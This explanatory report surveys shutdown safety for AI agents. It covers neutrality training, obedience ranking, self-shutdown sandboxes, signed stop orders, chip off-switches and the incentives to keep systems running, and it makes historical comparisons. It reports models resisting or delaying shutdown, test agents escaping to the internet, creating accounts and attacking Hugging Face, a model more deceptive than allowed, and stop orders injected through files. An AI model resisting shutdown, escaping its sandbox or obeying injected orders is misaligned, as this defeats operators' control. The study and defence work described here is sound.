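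Cullen and colleagues illustrate this with a simple game on a grid. The agent has two moves before it is shut down, enough to reach a coin worth 2. If it first steps on a button that delays the shutdown by one move, it can reach a coin worth 4 instead. An agent that maximises the value of its coins always presses the button. Thornley's agent should press it half the time and collect the most valuable coin it can reach in either case.

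Choosing at random would not make an agent safe if it also spent effort on changing when it is shut down. Thornley proved that, given some further conditions, an agent with these preferences never gives up anything to make a longer run more likely.

Suppose a short run would score 10 and a long run 20, and each is equally likely. The agent can give up 1 point to raise the chance of the long run to 90%. This would raise its average score from 15 to 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 19 = 18, so an agent that maximises its average score would do it. Thornley's agent compares the options separately for each run length. Giving up the point would lower its score from 10 to 9 in a short run and from 20 to 19 in a long run, so it declines. It behaves roughly like a person who is certain that nothing they do can change when they will die.

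### Training a model to be neutral

Cullen and colleagues train agents to behave this way by lowering the reward for repeating the same run length. The agent attempts the same task 32 times and cannot remember its earlier attempts. When two lengths are available, they multiply its reward by

0.9^(a − n/2)

where n is the number of earlier attempts and a is how many of those had the length it has just chosen. After four long runs, a fifth long run earns 0.9², or 81% of the normal reward, while a short run earns about 123%. Without a memory the agent can't take turns, so the best it can do is choose at random. The reward also depends on how close the agent came to the best possible result for the length it chose, so it still has a reason to do the task well. The team has proved that an agent that maximises this reward is as random as possible about length and as effective as possible within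 each length.

*Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* had tested the method on very simple agents. Cullen and colleagues applied it to neural networks and tested them on grids they had not seen. These networks collected a larger share of the coins available for their chosen run length than networks trained with an ordinary reward, by 11% with one training method and 18% with another. The researchers suspect choosing at random kept the networks from memorising the training grids.

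In a later account of the project, also called *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, the team trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 2,048 multiple-choice questions about shorter and longer runs. It then gave them 500 questions of a kind not used in training, in which the models could make a longer run more likely by accepting a lower score for each run length.

| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
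|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of choosing the longer run | 99.5% | 48.7% | 78.9% | 50.2% |
| Average probability of paying to influence shutdown | 62.0% | 29.7% | 41.8% | 22.7% |
| Questions on which paying was the likeliest choice | 59.4% | 0.6% | 53.0% | 0% |

The training carried over to the new kind of question, but the models still gave an average probability of 23% to 30% to the answer that influenced their shutdown, which is far too high for an emergency stop. Llama also generalized too broadly and became reluctant to influence shutdown even when doing so would have improved its score for every run length. The training and tests used only multiple-choice questions, and the team has yet to try the method on agents that carry out real computer tasks.

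### What does neutrality cost?

Thorstad's main objection to this training is that longer runs are often better, and an agent that ignores this performs worse. In the game with the two coins, always pressing the button earns 4, while pressing it half the time earns 3 on average. If the distant coin were worth 1,000, the figures would be 1,000 and 501, and the gap keeps growing without limit as the coin's value rises. Thorstad compares the agent to someone who doesn't pay taxes because they would be richer that way whether or not they went to jail, overlooking that not paying makes jail more likely.

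Thornley argues that such agents can still be useful. Outside simple games, an agent rarely gets to choose how long it runs. It faces some chance of shutdown at each moment, treats that chance as fixed and works on its task. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness compares only runs of the same length, and they plan to test overall performance. Some loss of usefulness is also unavoidable, because the operator doesn't want an agent that would do anything for a longer run.

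Neutrality does not stop an agent from creating other agents that lack it. The team replies that exact copies would be neutral too, and that making a capable copy without this property would be hard. A neutral agent would also make no extra effort to hide what it was doing, so people would probably notice. But noticing helps only if people recognise the danger. OpenAI let its test continue after finding its agents' message board.

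### Ranking obedience above every other aim

A penalty for resisting shutdown fails if the task is valuable enough to outweigh it. Benavoli and colleagues avoid this by giving each option two scores, one for obedience and one for the task. The system compares the obedience scores first and uses the task scores only to break a tie. After a stop order, stopping might score (1, 0) and continuing with an enormously valuable task (0, 1,000,000). The system stops because stopping has the higher obedience score. Philosophers call this kind of ranking lexical priority.

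An infinite penalty would work less well. If obedience were worth infinity, obedient actions with task scores of 5 and 7 would both total infinity, and the system could not choose the better one.

The obedience score has to depend on what the person wants. If nobody has ordered a shutdown, carrying on scores higher, so the system has no reason to switch itself off. Benavoli and colleagues prove that a system with this kind of ranking never blocks a shutdown that someone has ordered, never causes one that nobody has ordered, and otherwise chooses between tasks as before.

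They doubt that a system would reliably learn such a ranking from examples of people's choices. If the examples don't record whether the person had ordered a shutdown, the system learns whichever preference is more common and applies it all the time. They therefore suggest building the ranking in and using examples only to teach the system about its tasks.

The proof does not account for uncertainty about an action's effects. If obedience outranks everything, even a one-in-a-billion chance that sending an email will interfere with a later shutdown outweighs any benefit from sending it. Benavoli and colleagues describe the same problem in a robot that can never drive a car because it puts "do not kill" first. A designer could tell the system to ignore risks below some threshold, but many small risks can add up to a large one.

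*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) ranks an agent's task below four safety aims and proves that the agent accepts correction when it has a single decision to make. The paper also shows that accepting correction and benefiting people are logically independent, so an obedient system can still do harm if its operator gives bad orders.

Nobody seems to have built this ranking into a large model. In the closest experiments, Palisade and DeepMind stated it in a written instruction, which removed nearly all the resistance to shutdown. But an instruction is only one of many influences on a model's behavior, and nothing guarantees that it will always take priority.

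A system that puts stop orders first also has to recognise which orders are genuine. Otherwise, anyone who can put text in front of it could switch it off. Biyani and colleagues hid stop orders in files that agents read during their work, and gave the agents no way to check who had sent them. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of 32 such orders and Grok 4.6 for 15. Qwen 3.8 27B never stopped, but it had also failed to comply with almost half of the genuine orders when they were unsigned.

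### A system whose main goal is to be switched off

In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer (2026) proposes giving an AI system the main goal of being shut down. The system pursues its second goal, being helpful, only if it can't get itself switched off. Conitzer compares this to a safety valve that opens when the pressure gets too high. Two earlier groups of researchers had suggested similar designs.

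The design puts a deliberately weak sandbox inside one that is as strong as possible, with a shutdown button just outside the weak one. A system that can't get out to press the button does useful work instead. One that has become capable enough to be dangerous should be able to get out, and it then presses the button and switches itself off.

The designers must make sure that every dangerous ability opens the inner sandbox. To detect unrestricted internet access, for example, they could set up a public web page that shuts the system down when it visits. If OpenAI's test agents had had this goal and known about such a page, they might have switched themselves off soon after reaching the internet.

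Conitzer gives an informal proof that developers using this method would never create a dangerous system, but it needs four assumptions:

1. For every dangerous level of ability, some lower level is enough to escape the inner sandbox.
2. Developers test a system between those two levels before they build a more powerful one.
3. That system immediately escapes and presses the button.
4. The developers then stop building stronger systems.

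He calls these assumptions strong and says the proof is meant to show how much could go wrong. The third assumption fails if a system finds a harmful way to switch itself off, or first creates other AI systems to make sure it stays off. A button that is quick and easy to use should make both options less attractive. But a language model that has also learned to finish every task it receives might delay the shutdown until it had done its other work, as some models did in Palisade's experiment.

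Conitzer also notes that a system might waste time trying to escape, though he expects a well-designed one would soon give up and turn to its task. The other problem he raises is that people might come to depend on a system that one day works out how to switch itself off. He therefore recommends escape routes that a system either finds at once or never finds.

Conitzer reports no experiments. He presents the method as an addition to other safeguards, which is reasonable because it could work even if nobody noticed that a system had become dangerous. But the fourth assumption is about people, and developers whose system keeps switching itself off will be tempted to strengthen the inner sandbox and try again, much as OpenAI quickly resumed its tests in July 2026.

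## What must a shutdown order reach, and how is it verified?

No known design guarantees that an AI agent will accept shutdown, so operators need ways to stop one without its cooperation. An agent has no single off switch, because its model may run on one company's computers and its harness on another's, while its actions take effect in the systems of banks, shops and customers.

Perez calls stopping such a system "distributed", unlike the simple stop of an escalator, the ordered shutdown of a chemical plant or the networked stop of a railway. Because several parties share control of an agent, stopping it at one point may leave it active at another. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) adds that companies can turn off individual servers, but powerful AI systems run across many of them.

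Suppose a furniture company uses an agent to pay its suppliers. The harness runs on the company's server, an AI developer hosts the model, and the agent sends payment instructions to the company's bank. At 10:00 the agent misreads an invoice and sends £48,000 to the wrong account. An accountant notices a minute later and wants to stop the agent.

### Six places to stop an agent

| Place | Who controls it | How soon it works | What it can miss | Does the model have to cooperate? |
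|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own compliance | Anyone whose orders the agent accepts | After the current response, often within seconds | Programs the agent has already started | Yes |
| The harness | The company using the agent | Before the next action | Other copies of the agent, and programs outside the harness | No, if the agent can't change the harness |
| Credentials | The service that accepts them, such as the bank | Within seconds, or when a temporary pass expires | Instructions the service has already accepted, and other credentials | No |
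| Network links | The company's network staff or cloud provider | Seconds to minutes | Work that needs no connection | No |
| Servers | Whoever owns or rents them | Seconds for a known machine | Copies on machines that nobody has listed | No |
| Chips | Whoever would hold the licence keys | Hours to days, in current proposals | Chips without the switch | No |

The accountant can tell the agent to stop. This is the least disruptive method, because the agent can report what it has done before it stops, but it fails if the agent misunderstands, doubts or ignores the order.

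The harness can block the next payment. TechTarget's *Why businesses need an AI agent kill switch* describes a milder version, a quarantine that suspends one faulty task without crashing the agent, as well as automatic triggers such as a spending limit. But the model may already have written and started a program that sends a batch of payments, and that program can keep running after the harness stops calling the model.

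Credentials are the passwords, keys and logged-in sessions that give an agent access to other systems. If a bank rejects an agent's key, the agent can't use it to pay anyone, wherever the agent is running. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that works this way. According to Axios, an operator can halt one request, one session, one agent or a whole company account, and the product blocks the credentials the agent needs. MuleSoft says the order holds even if the agent tries to evade it, but that can be true only of credentials the product manages. In July 2026, OpenAI's responders also had to find accounts that the agents had created for themselves.

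The company can cut two network links. Cutting the link to the bank stops new instructions from arriving there, and cutting the link to the model stops the harness from receiving new proposals.

Shutting down a server stops everything running on it, which may include unrelated programs such as accounting software. Knowing which servers to shut down is harder, as OpenAI learned when it found a leftover copy in July 2026.

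The developer that hosts the model can also refuse to run it, but doing so may cut off far more people than intended. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Perez writes that the company couldn't separate its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. A-Team Insight, a trade publication on financial technology, recommends that companies be able to isolate a high-risk system without disabling unrelated services.

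### Stopping the agent doesn't cancel the payment

None of these stops recovers the £48,000. A-Team Insight warns that cutting computing power may prevent the model's next response without stopping actions already under way.

Whether a payment can be stopped depends on the payment system. A British "Faster Payment" usually arrives within seconds, and the sender can't cancel it. A payment through the older Bacs system takes three working days, and the bank can still withdraw it for part of that time. If the agent scheduled a payment for Friday, the bank will still send it that day unless someone cancels it at the bank, even if the company has scrapped the agent's server.

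The stop can also cause a duplicate payment. If the accountant halts the harness after the instruction has gone out but before the bank confirms it, the restarted harness may treat the payment as unsent and send it again. If each instruction has a unique reference, the bank can reject the duplicate.

The accountant therefore needs a record of everything the agent has sent, stored where the agent can't change it. She also needs her own access to the bank. If she and the agent share a password, cancelling it to stop the agent also locks her out when she needs to recall the payment.

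TechTarget mentions tools that restore a database or files to an earlier safe state. These tools can repair the company's own records but can't take money out of someone else's account. A delay arranged in advance would help more. If the bank held every payment above £5,000 for an hour, the accountant could still cancel this one at 10:01. However, every supplier with a large invoice would wait an hour longer to be paid.

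### The NCSC's advice on pulling the plug

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on autonomous AI agents on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI systems took unauthorised actions. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that formal guidance will eventually replace the interim advice.

The NCSC tells organisations that they should always be able to "pull the plug" on an agent immediately. Graham Turner explains in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that stopping the AI process may not be enough. The organisation may also need controls that quickly restrict network access and cut the agent's connection to the computers that run its model. For the furniture company, these are the links to the bank and to the developer.

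Several of the NCSC's other recommendations would make a stop easier:

- Each agent should have its own identity, so that an operator can block it without blocking people or other agents.
- Credentials should last for as short a time as possible. An intermediary program can also add them to the agent's requests, so that the agent never holds them.
- Network access should be off by default, with a list of permitted connections.
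- Logs should be impossible to alter where possible, so that investigators can trust them.
- Outsiders should be able to tell whose agent is contacting them. Hugging Face lacked this information in July 2026 and could not ask OpenAI to stop its agents.

The NCSC also suggests running early trials in office hours, when more people are available to step in. It warns that an agent can lose important instructions when it has to condense earlier text during a long task, as Yue suspected had happened with hers. Repeating the instructions may help, but the NCSC says organisations shouldn't rely on instructions alone.

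At the strictest of the NCSC's four levels of network restriction, the model runs on the organisation's own machines with no outside connection. An agent at that level can't send a payment, but cutting an external link won't stop it, so the operator has to be able to halt the process or the machine.

### Models that anyone can download

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who has the file of weights and suitable computers can run the model. Some developers publish this file, and they can't retrieve the copies that other people download.

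Qwen 3.8 27B, which had the highest rate of non-compliance in ShutdownMod's Terminal-Bench tests, is one of these open-weight models. It consists of 27 billion numbers, which at two bytes each take up 54 gigabytes and fit on a USB stick. Its developer, Alibaba, could stop distributing the file, but that would not affect copies on other people's disks. Alibaba also cannot force anyone to install a safer version or prevent them from retraining the model to ignore stop orders. Anthropic's withdrawal in June worked only because customers reached the models through computers that Anthropic or its partners controlled.

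The person running a copy of an open-weight model can still stop the harness, a bank can reject the copy's credentials, and a cloud company can shut down a server it rents out. Some organisations prefer open weights because no outside company can switch off a system they depend on. The danger is that the person running the copy can't or won't stop it, and nobody else knows where it is.

### How does a signature prove who sent the order?

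An agent that accepts stop orders needs a way to verify who sent them, and a name is not enough because anyone can type it. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), Natalie Shapira and colleagues tested AI agents that had email and chat accounts. One agent obeyed a stranger who was using its owner's name.

A password is better, but someone who intercepts it can use it again. A digital signature avoids this problem by using a pair of linked keys, which are very large numbers. The operator keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to every system that should accept its orders. A stop then works like this:

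1. The operator writes the order, for example "Stop task 417, 10:01, 5 December".
2. Software uses the private key and the exact text to calculate a signature.
3. The receiving system uses the public key to check that the signature matches the text.

If anyone changes a single digit of the order, the signature check fails. Nobody has a practical way to produce a valid signature without the private key, and the receiving system holds no secret that a thief could use to forge one.

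In ShutdownMod, Biyani and colleagues signed the full text of each shutdown order together with the task's identifier and the time of issue, so that nobody could record a genuine order and send it again later to stop something else. They gave the agent a short fingerprint of the public key in advance. The harness ran the check itself, so an agent got no credit for merely writing that it had verified the order.

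A valid signature proves only that someone used the private key. The sender may have stolen the key, or may be authorized to use it but wrong about the danger.

### Real orders ignored and false orders obeyed

An agent can make an error by ignoring a real stop order or by obeying a false one. Biyani and colleagues measured the first error with and without signatures, and the second with the false orders they had hidden in files. The table gives their results on Terminal-Bench.

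| Model | Failed to comply with real signed orders | Failed to comply with real unsigned orders | False orders obeyed, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 |
| Fable 5 | 0% | 23.0% | 1 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 |

On one set of tasks, six of the seven models had higher non-compliance rates when the orders had no signature. DeepSeek was the exception, by a margin that could be due to chance. On the other set, SWE-bench, DeepSeek's non-compliance rate rose from 3.6% to 16% without signatures, and only Grok showed no increase, because it always complied. Across both sets, in 77% of the non-compliant responses to unsigned orders, the agents carried on without refusing or asking for a delay.

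The agents had some reason to doubt the unsigned orders. On Terminal-Bench, a real order appeared at the end of the output from the agent's last command, where text from a file could also appear.

The signature may not be the only reason the results improved. In the signed tests, the agents also learned in advance that a stop order might come and how to respond. GPT-5.6 Sol checked the signature in only about 7% of these tests on Terminal-Bench but nearly always complied, so the advance instructions probably helped. Qwen failed to comply in 1.8% of the tests in which it had confirmed the signature and 28.7% of the others. But Qwen chose when to check, so this doesn't prove that checking made it more likely to comply. Every check on the two benchmarks confirmed that the order was real, so these tests can't show what an agent does when a check fails.

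Biyani and colleagues conclude that when agents cannot check an order, those that obey fewer false orders also disobey more real ones. The opposite results for Qwen and Gemini seem to support this. However, the false orders all used one wording, an emergency halt by a human overseer, while the real orders used six. With that wording, Fable 5 made few mistakes of either kind, obeying 96% of the real unsigned orders and only one false order. Gemini obeyed all of the real unsigned orders but also most of the false ones.

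Fable did well on both measures with this wording, even without signatures. It did much worse when warned that its budget was nearly used up. It failed to comply in 70% of those cases, which account for about half of its failures in the table.

A safer design has the harness check the signature and block the agent's actions itself. Shutdown then doesn't depend on the model accepting the order, and a false order in a file doesn't affect the harness. The false order might still cause the agent to stop work, so the agent should also be instructed to ignore stop orders that the harness hasn't confirmed.

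### Off-switches inside chips

A switch in the chip could still work when the operator controls none of the other places, for example if someone has stolen the chips or is running a downloaded model in a hidden data centre. In 2024, the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, proposed AI chips that would run only with an up-to-date licence. Axios reports that versions of the technology already exist, but the think tank says these need better protection against tampering.

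Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes putting thousands of small security circuits in each chip. Nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that someone has hidden and disconnected from the internet. Each circuit would therefore work like a dead man's switch:

1. When the chip powers on, the circuit has an allowance of zero and blocks the part of the chip it controls.
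2. It generates a random number, which the chip's owner passes to an authorising body.
3. The authorising body signs a licence for that number.
4. The circuit checks the signature with a public key built into the chip, and increases its allowance.
5. Each operation uses up one unit of the allowance. At zero, the circuit blocks its part of the chip again.

An old licence is useless because it doesn't match the new random number.

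Each circuit needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would take up about 0.5% of Nvidia's H100, which has 80 billion transistors. To unlock the chip, an attacker would have to defeat most of the circuits without damaging the parts they control. Another design uses a single guard processor in a tamper-proof case instead. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a single processor is easier to protect physically but creates a single point of failure.

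Petrie's switch could take days to stop a chip after the authorising body stopped renewing its licence, because Petrie suggests making licences last long enough to restore a broken connection before legitimate work stops. Since the allowance counts operations rather than hours, a chip working at half speed would run for twice as long. By comparison, the attack on Hugging Face took about two days. The switch would also stop all work on the chip, including work unrelated to the dangerous agent.

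Petrie proposes these circuits for future chips, which take years to design and manufacture. Chips already in data centres would never have them. Petrie had earlier proposed a version that uses security hardware already found in chips. That version could be deployed sooner but would be easier to defeat by physical attack.

The main objection is that the authorising body's keys would become a valuable target. A thief could use them to issue unlimited licences, and anyone who destroyed every copy could permanently disable all the chips that depended on them, perhaps including chips that a hospital or power company needed. Petrie acknowledges both dangers and recommends backups in several places, specialised hardware to store the keys, and different keys for different batches of chips. If a million chips shared one key, losing it could disable all of them. Dividing them into 100 equal batches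 would limit the damage from losing one key to 10,000 chips, but the authorising body would have 100 keys to guard.

### What if a key is lost, stolen or held by one person?

The danger depends on whether the key stops the system or keeps it running.

| | System that runs until it receives a signed stop order | System that runs only while someone renews its licence |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has the key any more | Nobody can send a valid stop order | The system stops, and nobody can restart it |
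| A thief has the key | The thief can stop the system | The thief can keep the system running |

The loss of a stop key is a dangerous undetected failure, so the operator should regularly send test orders signed with the real key.

If one person holds the only key, that person may be asleep, refuse to act or give in to blackmail. Petrie recommends requiring several independent parties to cooperate. Suppose five people hold keys and any three are enough. If each has an independent 90% chance of answering at night, the chance of reaching at least three is about 99%. If all five were needed, the chance would be 59%. If each key has an independent 1% chance of being stolen in a year, the chance that a thief gets at least three is about one in 100,000.

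These figures are optimistic if all five people use the same phone network or keep their keys in the same office. Reaching three people also takes longer than reaching one, which matters little for a licence that lasts days but could be disastrous when an agent is sending payments. A company could let any one of the five pause the agent and require three to restart it or delete it permanently.

Some emergency stops should work without a code. Requiring one for an escalator's stop button would prevent pranks, but most passengers would then be unable to stop the escalator when someone is trapped in the steps.

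Rocket destruct commands need a code, because a false order could kill a crew. The receivers on the space shuttle's boosters used a device called a code plug to reject other radio signals, and the safety officer had to send two separate commands, "arm" and "fire". The boosters separated about two minutes after launch, so the code had to protect them in flight for only that long. An AI company might use the same key for years, giving thieves much more time to steal it. It could instead create a new key for each stop order, as ShutdownMod did, but every agent would then need a secure way to learn which new key to trust.

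## What happens when those who pay want the system kept running?

An operator who has a working emergency stop and the keys to use it may still decide that stopping is too expensive. Suppose a company's system starts to behave oddly. Stopping it would cost the company $20 million. Letting it continue carries a 5% risk of an accident that does $1 billion of harm. The expected harm is 0.05 × $1 billion = $50 million, so stopping is clearly better overall.

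But suppose the company would pay for only a fifth of the damage, and neighbours, customers and taxpayers would pay the rest. Its own expected loss is then 0.05 × $200 million = $10 million. That is less than the cost of stopping, so the company keeps the system running.

| Whose losses count | Loss if the accident happens | Expected loss at a 5% risk | Risk above which stopping pays |
|---|---|---|---|
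| Everyone's | $1 billion | $50 million | 2% |
| The company's | $200 million | $10 million | 10% |
| The company's, if it would go bankrupt after losing $100 million | $100 million | $5 million | 20% |

At a 5% risk, the company would have to bear more than 40% of the harm before stopping made financial sense.

The manager who makes the decision may have even less reason to stop the system. If the manager lets it run, nothing goes wrong 19 times out of 20. If the manager stops it, the company certainly loses $20 million, and nobody can show that the stop prevented anything.

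The pressure to continue often comes from a sponsor, meaning anyone who pays for a project or depends on its results, such as an owner, investor, customer or government. But money doesn't explain every failure to use an available stop. The people who walked past the trapped man in Somerville had nothing to lose by pressing the button, and the public record contains no reason for the advice to let OpenAI's test continue in June 2026.

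### Challenger: a contractor reverses its advice

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. The forecast for launch time was about 26°F (−3°C). The engineers feared that the cold would make the rubber O-rings in the boosters' joints too stiff to seal quickly. On the coldest previous launch the O-rings had been at 53°F, and soot showed that hot gas had leaked past some of them.

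According to testimony before the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, Thiokol's head of engineering, Robert Lund, recommended in a telephone conference that NASA wait to launch until the O-rings were at least 53°F. George Hardy, a senior manager at the NASA centre responsible for the boosters, said he was "appalled", but added that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran NASA's booster project, objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule the night before a flight, after 24 flights without it, and said the rule might force NASA to wait until April.

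Thiokol asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about 30. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, argued against the launch until they could see that nobody was listening. Jerry Mason, a senior vice president, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the final decision without the engineers, and Thiokol told NASA to go ahead. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

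Thiokol's managers could have prevented the launch, since Hardy had said he would not overrule them. The commission concluded that they changed their position "to accommodate a major customer". Mason testified that NASA's remarks had made little difference to him, and both he and Lund remembered a calm discussion of the engineering. The evidence was also less clear than it seems in hindsight, because gas had leaked past O-rings on a launch at 75°F too.

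Lund gave another explanation. Thiokol normally had to prove its boosters were ready to fly, but that evening he felt he had to prove they would fail, and he couldn't. His account is compatible with the commission's conclusion, because a major customer can shift the burden of proof without anyone mentioning money.

Several NASA officials could also have postponed the launch, but they didn't know about the objections. Mulloy and his manager considered the matter settled and did not report the objections to the officials above them in the launch decision. The launch director, Gene Thomas, later testified that he would not have launched if he had known about the 53°F limit. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, kept arguing for a delay but was told the decision was not his concern.

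NASA had been worried about the O-rings for some time. In July 1985 Mulloy imposed a formal restriction on launches because of damage to these seals, then waived it for six flights in a row. Thomas and the most senior shuttle officials did not know about the restriction or the waivers. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that the commission also blamed an accelerating flight schedule and a safety programme that had become ineffective.

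### Piper Alpha: neighbouring platforms keep pumping

Piper Alpha was an oil and gas platform in the North Sea, run by Occidental. It exploded at about 10 p.m. on 6 July 1988, and the disaster killed 167 men, according to Hansard (1990), the record of the British Parliament.

Pipelines connected Piper Alpha to two other platforms, Tartan and Claymore. Their crews could see Piper Alpha burning but kept pumping oil and gas. Human Factors 101's *Piper Alpha* explains that they did not feel they had the authority to stop production without an instruction from shore. The gas pipeline from Tartan burst at about 10:20 p.m. and the one from Claymore an hour later, according to the Loss Prevention Bulletin, a chemical engineering journal.

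The managers of Tartan and Claymore could each have shut down their own platform. Piper Alpha's manager had no direct control over the other platforms, as BTW Media points out, and the explosions had cut communications between them. A platform manager therefore had to decide alone or wait for someone on shore who knew less about the fire.

An earlier shutdown might not have saved Piper Alpha. According to the blog moonmetrix, the gas pipelines held too much gas for the other platforms to release in time. But stopping the flow of oil would probably have helped, because all three platforms fed the same export pipeline.

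There is better evidence that money mattered before the fire. Steve Rae, a survivor, told a National Academies workshop that the platform normally closed for three to six weeks in summer so that workers could test its safety valves. In 1988, he said, demand for oil and the platform's cash flow were too high for Occidental to consider closing it. Workers tested the valves while the platform was producing, and the disaster began when staff started a pump whose safety valve was missing.

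Occidental had also decided against underwater valves that could have cut off the gas near the platform. The Press and Journal reports that Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, said managers had rejected the valves as impractical.

It is less clear that money influenced the crews of Tartan and Claymore that night. Stopping production would have been expensive, but the crews may have delayed only because they had no instruction to stop and communications had broken down.

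### Do workers use their right to stop a job?

Many companies in dangerous industries now give every worker stop-work authority, the right to halt a job that seems unsafe. *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?* (Havinga, Bancroft and Rae, 2021) examines how workers use it. One of the three researchers spent three months at a water company, where he accompanied six crews that repaired leaks and burst pipes.

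Crews stopped at least one job on more than half of the days he observed. Those who worked alone handed over all or part of almost half their jobs to another crew, usually because the other crew had better tools or more people, or because the job would have lasted beyond the end of the shift. Crews saw these handovers as a normal part of the work, not as safety decisions.

Written procedures rarely made anyone stop. Five of the six crews said a checklist they had filled in that day contained items they could not comply with, but they carried on because the next crew would have had the same problem. In the only stop linked to a checklist, the job was beside a railway and required a safety observer. The worker already knew the rule and stopped without opening the checklist.

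Crews found it easier to stop when colleagues took their concerns seriously, nobody demanded a justification and another crew could take over. They were more reluctant to stop when customers had no water or when the crew had already dug a hole. The size of the loss therefore affected their decisions, even though they weren't paying for it.

This was a small study at one company, and most of the jobs could wait. Shutting down a refinery is a much bigger decision. But two other studies also suggest that giving workers permission is not enough. MacGregor, Provan and Rae found that stopping depends on procedures, colleagues and technical conditions as well as on a worker's willingness. For *Why Formal Stop Work Schemes Do Not Work* (2017), Greenshields interviewed six people in western Canada and found that the schemes worked differently in practice from how companies described them. None of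 these studies can show how often workers across an industry use their authority to stop work.

Surveys are a poor way to find out what happens when those who pay want the system kept running. If asked about stopping unsafe work, Havinga's crews would probably have left out most of their handovers. Surveys are more useful for detecting fear. Safety+Health's *Stop-work authority* mentions one in which many employees said they feared retaliation if they stopped a job.

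Workers' answers about safety can also depend on who is asking. After a 2012 fire at its refinery in Richmond, California, Chevron disputed the Chemical Safety Board's description of its safety culture and said its own surveys showed that workers felt supported, Insurance Journal (2015) reported. But a year before the fire, workers at one of the Richmond plants had told a state investigator that "operators get ignored", according to a legislative analysis in CalMatters' *SB 966* (2026).

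### California's refinery rule

The Richmond fire began with a leaking pipe. Chevron's procedure for such leaks was to shut down the unit before looking for the cause, but staff tried to find and clamp the leak while the unit was running, according to the trade magazine ISHN. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Chevron Richmond Refinery Investigation Report* (2015) found that 40 people entered the unit during the leak. A cloud of flammable vapour engulfed 19 workers, who narrowly escaped, and about 15,000 local people later sought medical attention.

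Employees had tried for years to get vulnerable pipes fully inspected or replaced, but none of them had the authority to make it happen.

In 2017 California adopted a new safety rule for refineries. The text published by the California Department of Industrial Relations gives people different powers:

- Any worker, including a contractor's employee, may refuse a task that could reasonably result in death or serious injury.
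- Any worker may recommend that a unit shut down partly or completely.
- The qualified employee in charge of the unit may order the shutdown.

The refinery must keep a record of every recommendation and every shutdown. A manager can still reject a worker's recommendation, but investigators can later find out that the worker made it. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board had proposed a stronger right, under which workers could stop work they considered unsafe until the employer resolved the problem or the regulator intervened.

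Refineries have become much safer under the rule but still have significant accidents and malfunctions, according to the California Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025). The rule also introduced many other requirements, so the improvement can't be credited to stop-work authority alone.

The oil industry sued over the rule in 2019 and settled in 2024. The California Senate Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement's *Refinery and chemical plants* (2026) explains that regulators agreed to propose changes, including to how workers take part in safety planning. Unions feared that the revision would weaken workers' protections and supported a bill to write the existing ones, including stop-work authority, into state law. The industry objected mainly to a provision that let unions choose the workers' representatives. The bill passed the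 state Senate 30 to 9, but the Assembly moved it to its inactive file on 31 August 2026.

### OpenAI's board loses a fight with its staff and investors

In 2023, a nonprofit board controlled OpenAI under an unusual structure meant to limit investors' power. The board's duty was to the nonprofit's mission of benefiting humanity.

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board removed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to the company, offered jobs to Altman and any employees who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and other investors pressed for his return. Within five days OpenAI agreed to reinstate him, and most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats.

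Money was only one possible motive for the staff. The crisis put at risk a planned share sale that would have let employees sell stock at a price valuing OpenAI at about $86 billion. Many employees were also loyal to Altman, and the board had given them little explanation.

The board was not trying to shut down an AI system. According to OpenAI's summary, a law firm that reviewed the events found that concerns about product safety or the pace of development did not lead to Altman's removal. Helen Toner, one of the directors who lost their seats, later said Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.

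Even so, the crisis revealed a weakness in the board's power. A board needs employees to carry out a shutdown, and it may have to back down if nearly all of them can leave together for a company ready to hire them.

### A shelved model and two stock listings

OpenAI has also chosen safety over an early release. It had planned to release its GPT-6.1 Astra model in October 2026 but shelved it after internal safety tests, Reuters reported on 28 September. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

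Holding back the model was probably easier than shutting down one that customers already depended on. OpenAI was also under investigation over the attack on Hugging Face, so another incident would have been especially damaging. It released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The case shows that a company under commercial pressure can hold back a product, but not what it would do without a replacement nearly ready.

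That pressure may soon change. OpenAI and its rival Anthropic are preparing to sell shares to the public, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). If a listed company delays an important model, its share price may fall the same day. But it must also tell investors about serious risks, and they can sue if it misleads them. Neither company has listed its shares yet, so there is no evidence of which effect will be stronger.

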